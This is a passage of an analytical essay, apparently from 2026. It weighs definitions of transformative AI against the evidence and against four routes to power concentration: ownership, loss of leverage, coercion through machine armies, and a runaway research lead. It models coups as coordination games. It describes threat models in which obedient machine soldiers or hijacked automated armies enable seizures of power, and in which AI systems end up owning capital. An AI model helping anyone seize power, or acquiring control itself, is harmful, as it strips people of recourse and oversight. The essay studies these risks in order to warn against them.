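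ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working notes. The first score is the fairer comparison with other models.

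FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch now considers the set saturated, so scores on it no longer distinguish the best models from each other. The two scores in the table are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the set in June 2026, reducing it from 50 problems to 43.

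The figures on AI research are the most relevant to definitions based on a single decisive activity, but they come from the developers. In its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

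Applied to this evidence, the definitions give different answers:

| Definition | Evidence in 2026 | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth is 3 to 5 times its historical average | TFP growth shows no break from recent levels | No |
| σ is above 1 | No timely estimate for the whole economy | Unknown |
| Capital can drive growth on its own | Growth is near its average, and capital's share of the electronics supply chain is flat at around half | No sign of it |
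| AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Very high scores in mathematics and reasoning, but no agreed test of work | Disputed |
| AI research slows by less than 25 percent without technical staff (Cotra) | People supervise, set priorities and often intervene | Probably not |

### Why the economic evidence lags behind the test scores

One explanation is that firms have not had time to use what AI can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far, and attribute the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that probably predate the spread of generative AI. Likewise, in Luduvice and Pinheiro's data, AI capital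 is still worth less than 5 percent as much as the country's buildings and other structures.

The tracker's July ratings also came two months before Astra's release, and its one-year averages react slowly. If annual growth had jumped from 2 to 6 percent in April 2026, the average for the year to June would have been only 3 percent. But a lag can explain almost any missing effect, so anyone who relies on this explanation should expect productivity to rise first in the industries that use AI most, and should lose confidence in it if that doesn't happen.

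Another possibility is that the tests measure something other than useful work. Mathematics problems and puzzles have clear answers, but much paid work consists of deciding what the problem is and persuading other people to accept the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

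Computing shows that a capability can improve enormously without much effect on growth. Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012. Yet growth in American total factor productivity averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted slightly downwards. In the interview with Patel, Trammell gives a pessimistic version of Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power for the same money), in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it.

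There is some evidence that AI is different. Patel points out that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available. This suggests that customers are finding valuable uses for computing power faster than the industry can supply it, though shortages may also contribute. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres have also risen in price. So the tests probably do measure something people will pay for, but high demand for chips is much weaker evidence that AI can replace a worker.

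Faulty statistics are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Nordhaus considered the argument that official figures miss much of the benefit of information technology, and found that businesses bought 77 percent of that technology in 2002. If better software lets an airline fill more seats, the gain appears in the airline's measured output, even if statisticians misjudge the software's quality. Official figures could miss the benefit of AI that gives consumers free advice, but they would be much less likely to miss AI that transformed ordinary firms.

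It is also possible that AI is already changing the economy in a way these indicators will reveal only when it is too late to respond. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose direct measures of economic impact over leading but more speculative ones, which makes false alarms less likely but delays real ones. When the lab launched the tracker, along with faster-moving measures of employment and adoption, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on lagging indicators. Korinek said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" in July, when the lab published the economists' statement on AI.

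Nordhaus's simulation supports this concern. Its σ is 1.25 from the first year, so capital is a gross substitute for labour throughout, but growth takes about 70 years to explode. With the figures used earlier, capital's share rises by about 0.6 points in the first year, not much faster than the 0.47 points a year that Nordhaus measured in the United States after 2000. The early decades of a singularity could thus look much like the recent past. Many other causes could produce the same trend, so it does not show that a singularity has begun. The data of 2026 are good evidence that growth has not yet taken off, but poor evidence against gross substitution.

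Interest rates might give earlier warning, because they depend partly on what people expect. Someone who expects to be several times richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer her a higher return. The lab considers the ten-year real interest rate mild evidence of transformation. But government borrowing can also push rates up, and rates won't reflect changes that investors don't expect.

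## How AI could concentrate power, and what each route depends on

A test score or growth rate matters to the study of power only if something connects it to a small group's control over other people. Writers on AI have described four routes from AI to such control. The owners of capital could end up with nearly all income. Governments and companies could stop needing most people's work, and so have less reason to treat them well. A ruler could use AI in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Or one developer or state could get so far ahead in AI that nobody could resist it. Each route depends on a different quantity, so a definition of TAI that is useful for anticipating one may not be useful for anticipating another.

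### Ownership

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. While capital and labour were complements, buying more machines lowered the return on machines and raised wages, so accumulation corrected the income inequality it caused.

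AI could remove this correction by making capital a substitute for labour. As capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, people's incomes become roughly proportional to what they own.

What they own is much less equal than what they earn. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

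| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | Well over 0.9 |

The figure for shares is their own estimate. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half owns 1 percent. Even if everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9. For comparison, the highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

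The first two figures in the table give a rough idea of how inequality would rise with capital's share of income. If the people with the highest wages are also the wealthiest, and everyone earns the same return, then

income Gini = labour share × wage Gini + capital share × wealth Gini

With a capital share of 40 percent, an income Gini of 0.42 implies a wage Gini of 0.2. If capital's share then rises to 60 percent, the income Gini rises to 0.53. At 80 percent it is 0.64, slightly above the South African record, and at 100 percent it is 0.75.

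Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise, because the rich own more of the capital that automation would make productive. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares would gain more value, and shares in new companies built around AI might gain the most. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at about 0.95 if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and lost no wealth.

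People don't all save the same fraction, however, and the difference matters more when returns are high. Suppose two equally rich families live entirely on the returns from their capital. One reinvests 90 percent of its returns and the other reinvests 50 percent. If capital returns 5 percent a year, the first family is 1.8 times as rich as the second after 30 years. If capital returns 20 percent, it is about eight times as rich.

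Returns also differ, partly because large investors can buy shares in private companies that small investors can't. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue because more of a company's value now lies in secret technology that outsiders can't easily assess. So far, founders of new companies have overtaken some of the people who were already rich, but this would stop if AI systems founded the companies and existing investors owned the AI.

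Critics doubt that today's owners would keep what they have. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the argument assumes someone will enforce human property claims indefinitely and at any scale. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how people might lose control to AI, commented under Trammell and Patel's essay that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital. He argues that new kinds of capital would appear too quickly for people to hold a share of everything, and that AI systems would know best which ones to buy.

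*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on a paper that Kulveit co-wrote, replies that AI systems can compete without owning anything. A person can let an AI invest for her without supervision and still keep the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could quickly build more computers to run competing systems, which might push wages down to the cost of running the systems. This reply is good as long as the AI serves its owner's interests, which the notes assume, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz. An owner who can't enforce her property rights keeps her property only as long as those who can enforce them let her. The ownership route therefore depends partly on who controls the police and the army.

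New bottlenecks could also change who is richest. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Cote, who compares forecasts of this kind to a prediction in 1850 that any country without coal would be terribly poor two hundred years later. Some of today's rich may own assets that will lose their importance as coal did. But whatever becomes scarce next will have owners too, so a new bottleneck might not make ownership any more equal. A bottleneck in human work would be an exception, because it would restore labour's share of income. Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources, which now earn a small share of income, would earn nearly all of it if robot factories and solar panels eventually filled the world.

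Governments could tax capital and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this would in one way be easier than it is now, since people would no longer need to keep most of their earnings as a reward for hard work. But capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital after about a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return. Robot factories could also move to places without a trained workforce, or to international waters.

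Countries can now pressure tax havens because most havens have small economies. The United States overcame Swiss banking secrecy in 2010 by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that did not report their American customers. If capital could grow without workers, a haven that attracted enough of it might become too large to threaten. Trammell and Patel therefore think an effective tax would need international coordination, and they are not very hopeful about it.

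Unequal wealth is not the same as concentrated power. Mowshowitz would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and a stable political system. He takes the fear that wealth turns into power more seriously, and quotes the investor Paul Graham's examples of tilting elections, buying news media and paying bribes for pardons. How far the ownership route leads to control over other people depends on how easily money can buy such things. Neither the capital share nor the Gini coefficient measures this.

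### Leverage

People who own almost nothing can still withhold their work. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argued that AI able to replace labour would weaken society's incentives to care about people, while making those who already have power more effective and harder to remove. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that includes a revised version of his, sets out the mechanism in more detail:

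1. Governments and large companies need people's work, because it produces most tax revenue and profit.
2. They therefore gain by investing in people, for example through schools, roads and reliable courts.
3. Educated people with money and legal rights can organise, vote and change employers, so they can demand more.
4. AI takes over the work, and revenue comes increasingly from the companies that own or use it.
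5. Investment in people stops paying for itself, and people have less to withhold when they object.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $88 billion from people's earnings and spending and $12 billion from companies. A training programme that costs $5 billion a year and raises people's tax payments by 10 percent brings in $8.8 billion, so it pays for itself. If people provide only $25 billion of the revenue and AI companies provide the rest, the same programme brings in $2.5 billion, which is half its cost. The government might still run it, but for reasons other than revenue.

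*The Intelligence Curse* proposes watching for this in the sources of state revenue. In 2022, company taxes provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI made the budgets of countries without oil look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, their governments would depend less on what their people earn.

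Those in power depend on people for more than revenue. A hospital might contribute nothing to the budget, but a government would still be in trouble if the nurses went on strike. The right measure of this dependence is how much those in power would lose if people stopped cooperating. In the production function discussed earlier, this loss can far exceed labour's share of income.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about governments that get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits. Such governments would have little reason to make sure citizens are represented. AI could also give them unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to organise against this. On this account, ordinary competition and the search for efficiency could concentrate power without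 anyone plotting to take it.

**Evidence from oil states**

Political scientists have studied governments that don't depend much on their people's work since at least 1970, when Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states, which receive large payments from abroad, usually for oil. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy observed that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, and can use the money to buy off pressure groups or suppress opponents. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation".

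The idea seems to fit some oil-rich countries but not others. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from oil and other resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle controlled the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt, so its people apparently had leverage that did not come from their economic value.

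Norway differs from both because it was a stable democracy with an honest, capable civil service before it found oil. Its state fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* reports studies suggesting that democracies manage natural resources more prudently, though it warns that many studies in this field have methodological problems.

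Smith and Waldner doubt that oil generally harms democracy. In their data, Latin American oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, while Middle Eastern producers stayed autocratic. They argue that any political curse from oil is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the evidence has survivorship bias because it comes only from states that lasted. When they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse. Oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

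This weakens the leverage argument, because oil states are its main historical evidence. Still, no oil state has been in the situation that worries L Rudolf L, where rulers don't need people for anything. An oil state needs few workers to produce its revenue, but it still needs people to run ministries, teach children and carry weapons. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI would keep improving. The studies give good reason to reject a simple rule that governments neglect people whose work doesn't fund the state, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if rulers didn't need people at all.

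**Democracy as an independent check**

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that nearly every developed country already supports many people whose work has little market value, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. The arrangement can sustain itself because a rich person who refuses to pay tax faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund. Trammell and Ho see no reason in principle why such transfers could not continue once most people's work is worth little.

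The comparison with pensioners is only partly reassuring. Pensioners have votes and working relatives, many current taxpayers expect to become pensioners, and their governments still depend on workers in general. According to a theory that Trammell and Patel mention, democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If so, the vote is partly a result of workers' economic power and could weaken when they lose that power. If democracy can survive on law and habit, as Norway's did when oil money arrived, the loss of economic power would be much less dangerous.

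Trammell and Ho consider ways to replace the leverage that people get from work. A universal basic income gives people money but no control over the machines that produce it. A state investment fund gives the public some control, and shares held by individual citizens give them more. In the most extreme option, each citizen would own some valuable equipment with a switch that turns it off, so people could interrupt production much as striking workers do. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly as an illustration, and warn that the switches would be immensely risky if implemented badly.

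Trammell and Patel suggest that people might have power because they can destroy things, rather than because production needs them. Kulveit replies that biological weapons mostly threaten people, so they would threaten a state less as machines took over its functions. If the threat did work, rulers would also have a reason to reduce or confine a population that could make it. He notes that governments now depend on people for administration, policing and defence, and consent at elections, and he expects all these forms of dependence to fall at about the same time as labour's share of income. This framing seems right, but the declines need not be simultaneous. Licensing rules might preserve human officials long after machines could do their work, and an army might automate well before the rest of the economy.

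This route is slow, so there may be time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to understand the problem much better as it unfolds, and to have AI's help in solving it. But those who lose leverage first may be unable to make anyone else act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the gradual scenarios themselves, which it says all assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while robots still needed human technicians, for example, technicians would keep their leverage even if office workers had lost theirs.

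### Coercion

Rulers need some people's cooperation even when they don't need most people's work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed many others to go along, and that AI could remove this need by replacing soldiers and officials. An illegal order has no effect until someone carries it out. Each person who receives it might refuse, warn others or change sides, but a machine that obeys whoever controls it would simply carry it out.

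Suppose a plot needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.6 percent. If machines take over 90 of the roles, that chance rises to 60 percent. Real plotters choose their allies carefully and people influence each other, so the exact figures mean little, but the example shows how the need for many participants can protect a country even if most of them are willing to obey.

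Money alone doesn't remove a ruler's need for cooperation. Oil made the shah of Iran less dependent on his people's taxes, but he still fell in the 1979 revolution. Smith and Waldner cite Theda Skocpol's explanation that he fell because he did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class. A ruler with a machine army might not need such an alliance. Trammell and Patel also note that a robotic military could make revolutions much easier to suppress.

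*The Intelligence Curse* uses the shift from bronze to iron to show how weapons can affect the number of people a ruler needs. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. Machine soldiers could reverse this change if only a few people controlled them. Cheap drones might instead spread power as iron did, by enabling small groups to defeat established armies, though rule by whoever has the most drones would not necessarily be more democratic.

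This route depends on substitution in only a few occupations. Suppose soldiers, police officers and senior officials make up 2 percent of a country's workforce and earn 2 percent of all wages. If machines replace all of them and nobody else, and output stays the same, labour's share of national income falls from 60 percent to 58.8 percent. Economists would have trouble distinguishing that drop from ordinary variation. The economy-wide elasticity of substitution might hardly change, because hospitals, farms and restaurants would need as many people as before.

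A ruler who fears a mutiny might pay ten times a soldier's wage for a machine that will not mutiny, whereas a firm would need the machine to be cheaper than a person. A definition that requires AI to do a job at roughly human cost could therefore miss machine soldiers that are expensive but already in service.

The strongest reason to doubt that AI armies would make coups easier is that the people who build the machines can limit what they do. *The Intelligence Curse* expects control over AI armies to be more centralised but also tighter, because the software can restrict who may give which orders. A machine might be programmed to refuse to fire on a parliament, or to accept certain orders only if several independent officials approve them. *The Intelligence Curse* considers the net effect on the ease of coups uncertain.

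Software rules could be more reliable than a soldier's conscience, but only if the person they are meant to restrain can't change them. A coup against a large conscript army requires many people not to intervene, while a coup that works by changing the software might require only the few people who have access to it. The number to track is therefore how many independent people could still stop an order. Automating an army could raise or lower that number, depending on the design of the system and the law, as well as on how capable the AI is.

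*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers AI-enabled coups more worrying than the slow loss of leverage, because coups would concentrate power in fewer hands and it might be too late to respond by the time the danger was apparent. Warning signs that appear before anyone has automated an army are therefore very valuable.

### Lead

All the routes so far involve AI doing work outside the companies that develop it. A developer could instead start by using AI in its own research. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress may speed up as each generation of systems helps build a better one. *The Intelligence Curse* describes how a company or country might gain a decisive enough advantage this way to impose its will on the rest of the world.

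The size of the leader's advantage depends largely on how long its lead is and how much automation speeds up research. Suppose one developer automates its research three months before its nearest rival. If automation makes progress ten times as fast, the leader makes 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before the rival automates too. The lead is still three months in calendar time, but the leader's systems may now be a generation or two better. If automation only doubles the speed of progress, the leader makes six months' worth in that time, which puts it in a good commercial position but probably wouldn't let it take control of the world.

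The speed-up depends on what AI research needs besides researchers. Suppose half the work is running experiments that must wait for scarce computing time, and the other half is writing code. With the task model used earlier and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited coding ability would only double the rate of progress. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them. People who expect a sudden leap and those who don't disagree mainly about whether that would be enough to overcome the shortage of computing time.

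*The Intelligence Curse* expects slower progress and several competing powers. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superhuman coders lead to superhuman AI researchers, which quickly develop general-purpose robots. *The Intelligence Curse* doesn't rule this out, but argues that AI will improve fastest where it has plenty of data or can practise on a computer. In that case, growth would have to wait for robots, and the first developer to automate its research would not automatically gain an enormous lead. Rivals might have time to catch up or steal the leader's work.

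A lead in software could still be dangerous without robots. Cyberattacks need little hardware beyond the computers that launch them, and a developer with much better AI could use it to earn money, influence officials or help a government against its enemies. The lead would then contribute to one of the other routes. To use force, a developer would probably need its own weapons or the cooperation of a state that had them, so the number of people who could refuse to help would matter here too.

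A country could also gain a decisive lead through growth. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, partly because better equipment could make their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to end under full automation, after which countries' incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. If one country attracted more investment than the others, it could pull away. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grew by 30 percent a year while the others grew by 3 percent, it would produce more than all of them together in less than five years, compared with more than a century if it grew by 4 percent.

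This version of the route would show up in growth statistics well before the country overtook the others, though perhaps not early enough for them to agree on a response. A lead in research would be much harder to detect, because it could develop inside a single company, and most of the evidence would come from that company.

*The Intelligence Curse* objects to a single winner even if people trust its intentions. If the winner turned out to be corrupt, or a later transfer of power went wrong, nobody would have any recourse.

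### Which definition would give warning

A definition of transformative AI gives useful warning if AI meets it while the people who stand to lose can still do something about it. If power concentrates through ownership, even a late warning may be early enough, because fortunes take decades to diverge and voters could still tax them in the meantime. A delay of a year or two might be too long for a coup or a decisive research lead.

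The substitution definition suits the ownership route best, because that route works through a rising capital share. It also captures the leverage people have from production, but not the leverage they have from votes or from soldiers' ability to refuse orders. It would probably miss the other two routes until after they had happened, because a company can automate its own research, or a state can automate its army, without making capital a gross substitute for labour in the economy as a whole.

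Capability definitions can detect those two routes sooner if they test the right work. A threshold based on most paid jobs could be met too late, because AI might be able to replace soldiers or AI researchers long before then. A test of AI research would give early warning of a lead in AI but might not show whether AI could replace soldiers. Karnofsky's criterion on surveillance and weapons names the right technologies for the coercion route, but those technologies might let a ruler do without an army's cooperation long before they caused a transition as large as Karnofsky requires.

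| Route | What it depends on | Outcome definition (TFP growth at 3 to 5 times its average) | Substitution definition | Broad capability (most paid work) | One decisive activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Capital's share of income, who owns the capital, and differences in saving and returns | Perhaps, if growth speeds up while voters can still tax capital | Yes | Yes, possibly decades early | Only an indirect sign |
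| Leverage | What those in power would lose if people stopped cooperating | Unreliable, since leverage can fall without fast growth | Partly, because it covers production but not votes or force | Yes, but it can't show whether anyone has replaced the workers | No, unless wider automation follows |
| Coercion | How many independent people could still stop an order | No | No, because a few occupations are enough | Possibly too late | Yes, if the activity is military, police or government work |
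| Lead | The length of the lead and the speed-up from automated research | No, unless the lead comes from national growth | Probably too late | Possibly too late | Yes, if the activity is AI research and outsiders can check the result |

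## Whether a graded definition serves the analysis of power better

A 2026 essay mapping research on extreme power concentration leaves AGI vague because its author expects power to concentrate on a continuum as AI improves. The author also thinks that "capital becomes a gross substitute for labour" is a pretty good economic definition. But capital either is a gross substitute for labour or it isn't, so this definition can't show how far along the continuum a country has moved.

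The two ideas are still compatible, because a definition can identify a mechanism without measuring its progress. The essay's main argument is that people lose leverage once those in power no longer need their work, and that control then passes to the few people who own capital. A runaway lead in AI research would amplify this but isn't necessary. Gross substitution is a reasonable name for this mechanism. To measure its progress, one could treat σ as a quantity or ask in which sectors capital has become a substitute for labor.

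### Substitution as a quantity

In the production function used earlier, σ and capital's share of income together determine how much output the economy would lose if everyone stopped working. Without labour, output is a^(1/ρ)AK. Dividing this by normal output gives the capital share raised to the power 1/ρ, which is the same as σ/(σ − 1). For any σ above 1, therefore,

loss = 1 − (capital share)^(σ/(σ − 1))

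| σ | Loss if capital's share is 40% | If it is 70% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 2 | 84% | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 68% | 36% | 12% |
| infinite | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The loss is total when σ is 1 or less, but above 1, σ alone is a poor guide to its size. At σ = 2, the loss can be 84 percent or 19 percent, depending on how much capital the economy has accumulated. A graded version of the substitution definition would work better if it used the loss as its scale instead of σ.

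This measure needs an estimate of σ, which economists don't currently have for AI. It also assumes everyone stops work at once. A strike by power station engineers could do damage far out of proportion to their share of the workforce, while some other groups might strike for weeks unnoticed.

### Substitution sector by sector

Asking separately for each sector whether capital is a gross substitute for labour avoids the need for one national σ, but the answers don't add up to a useful total. Suppose that in one country capital has become a gross substitute for labour in industries that pay 30 percent of wages, but not in the army or police. In another country it has become a substitute only in the army and police, which pay 2 percent of wages. An index weighted by wages would score the first country 15 times as high, although a coup might well be easier in the second.

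The rest of the essay fits this sector-by-sector reading better than it fits a single σ, because it discusses armies, government and public opinion separately from the economy. But each sector depends on others. An army without human soldiers may still need human mechanics, programmers and fuel suppliers, and any of them might refuse to help. A low σ in those occupations would limit what the army's commander could do.

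### The case for a scale

Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar describes Hadshar's view that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries to work at human speed will work on AI. A small group with a vast AI workforce might get around them. Elections would continue but matter less and less, and a definition that requires a seizure of power would never apply.

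Countermeasures also take time. Suppose an index of people's leverage starts at 100 and falls by 4 points a year. A country wants to give every citizen a stake in a public investment fund, which takes eight years to negotiate and set up. It has to finish before the index reaches 50, after which the owners of capital could block the law. The index reaches 50 after twelve and a half years, so work on the fund has to begin within four and a half years, when the index will be at 82. If the index fell by 8 points a year, it would reach 50 in just over six years, and the country couldn't finish the fund in time even if it began immediately.

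A sharp line at 82 would give the right signal in the slower case, so the example doesn't count against sharp lines in general. It does show that choosing a good line requires knowing both the level and the speed of the decline, and a yes-or-no test doesn't provide either.

It is also unclear, as Hadshar notes in *New 80k problem profile*, whether to intervene early, while checks are eroding, or late, when someone openly tries to take power. If people lose the ability to make sense of what is happening, the damage may become irreversible early, because they may be unable to organise any later response. A graded measure at least makes early intervention possible.

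### Coups as coordination games

The best argument for a sharp line is that power can change hands abruptly even when the causes build up slowly. Coups are the clearest case. The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats them as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. War on the Rocks notes that he rejects the more common comparisons with battles and violent elections. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that officers mainly want to avoid a civil war or fighting one another, so they support whichever side they expect the rest of the army to support. A claim that the coup has succeeded becomes true if enough officers believe it, so plotters try to broadcast it to everyone at once, which lets each officer know that all the others have heard it.

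A small example shows how replacing a few people with machines could flip the outcome. An army has ten units, each under one officer, and a coup needs six of them. Three officers would never join. The other seven would join if enough units were already taking part. One of them requires three units, another requires four, and so on up to nine. Nobody is willing to go first, so no coup can start. Now the army replaces the three loyal officers' units, one at a time, with machine units that obey the plotters:

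| Machine units | Officers who join | Units in the coup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No coup |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Fails |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Fails |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | Succeeds |

With three machine units, the officer whose threshold is three joins. That makes four, which brings in the next officer, and so on until the whole army has changed sides. Automation rose by the same ten percentage points at each step, but only the last increase changed the outcome.

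The example adapts Granovetter's model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square, of whom one would riot alone, one would riot if one other person did, one if two others did, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If someone who requires two others replaces the person who requires one, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

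The outcome depends on which officers the machines replace, as well as how many. If the three machine units had replaced the officers who required three, four and five units, the remaining willing officers would all have required at least six, and the coup would have failed with three. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups as coordination within an elite, where weapons, command and proximity count and numbers add nothing. In that model, a few machines guarding the presidential palace could matter more than thousands at the border.

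Real people don't follow fixed thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. In the example with two machine units, the coup would reach the six units it needs if the officers who normally require three, four, five and six units each joined one unit early. The tipping point would then be a range over which a coup becomes steadily more likely. That weakens the case for any exact line, but two machine units would also no longer be completely safe.

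### A cutoff in regime strength

Economists get a similar result without giving each officer a fixed threshold. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a model in which a coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. Someone who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, so joining is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of success is greater than k/(b + k).

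Nobody knows θ exactly, but each person has her own estimate. Suppose these estimates are very precise. A person who is just undecided can't tell whether others are more or less optimistic than she is, so to her every turnout from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ. Setting this equal to k/(b + k) gives the cutoff:

highest θ at which a coup succeeds = b/(b + k)

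If the gain from success is twice the loss from failure, regimes fall when a coup needs fewer than two-thirds of its potential participants to join, and survive when it needs more.

Machines that always obey the plotters raise the cutoff. If they make up a fraction m of the participants, it becomes

1 − (1 − m) × k/(b + k)

With the same payoffs, the cutoff rises from 73 to 77 percent when the machines' share of participants rises from 20 to 30 percent. A regime whose overthrow requires 75 percent therefore survives with the smaller share of machines and falls with the larger. Most of the participants who bring it down are human, and they join only because the machines have changed what they expect from one another. Machines that refused unlawful orders would have the opposite effect.

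Sutton's (2016) review *Seizing Power*, which shares its title with Singh's book, finds the theory convincing in the case studies of coups, which include about eight from Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The statistical evidence is weaker. It covers all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, but only two findings support the theory, that coups by senior officers succeed more often and that coups succeed more often in countries where earlier ones did. The first may simply reflect that senior officers command more troops. Baker and colleagues add that laboratory experiments give only limited support to the theory behind their cutoff.

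The history of coups is also a poor guide to how safe a regime is. Baker and colleagues note that attempts have become rarer while the success rate has stayed fairly stable. Capozza attributes this to plotters acting only when the odds justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects their calculation and is no evidence about the regimes they attack. A country could go decades without an attempt and then face one soon after machines improved the plotters' odds.

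### Irreversible steps and delayed action

Some losses of power would be much harder to undo than others with the same score. If labour's share of income falls to 32 percent, voters may still be able to tax capital and give the proceeds to workers, but if a ruler with a machine army abolishes elections, citizens can't vote to restore them. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "lock-in" for a path that has become extremely difficult to leave, with the QWERTY keyboard as a harmless example. A scale that measures how much power a group has, but not whether anyone could still take it away, would leave out the most important difference between these two cases.

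Automated weapons could also make the change very sudden. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, not just disable it. In the example with ten units, the plotters might gain all three machine units in one night, while the share of automated units stayed at 30 percent.

A scale may also never prompt anyone to act. Suppose a parliament votes each year on whether to automate one more of the ten units. The third vote looks like the two before it, and a member who accepted 20 percent has no obvious reason to refuse 30. A law that required a two-thirds majority and an outside inspection before the third unit could be automated would at least force a decision.

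It is hard to know where to put the line. Officers have good reasons to hide how readily they would join a coup, and Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does. A parliament that can't observe the real tipping point would have to set its legal limit well below the best estimate, which would prevent some harmless automation.

### Three hypothetical economies

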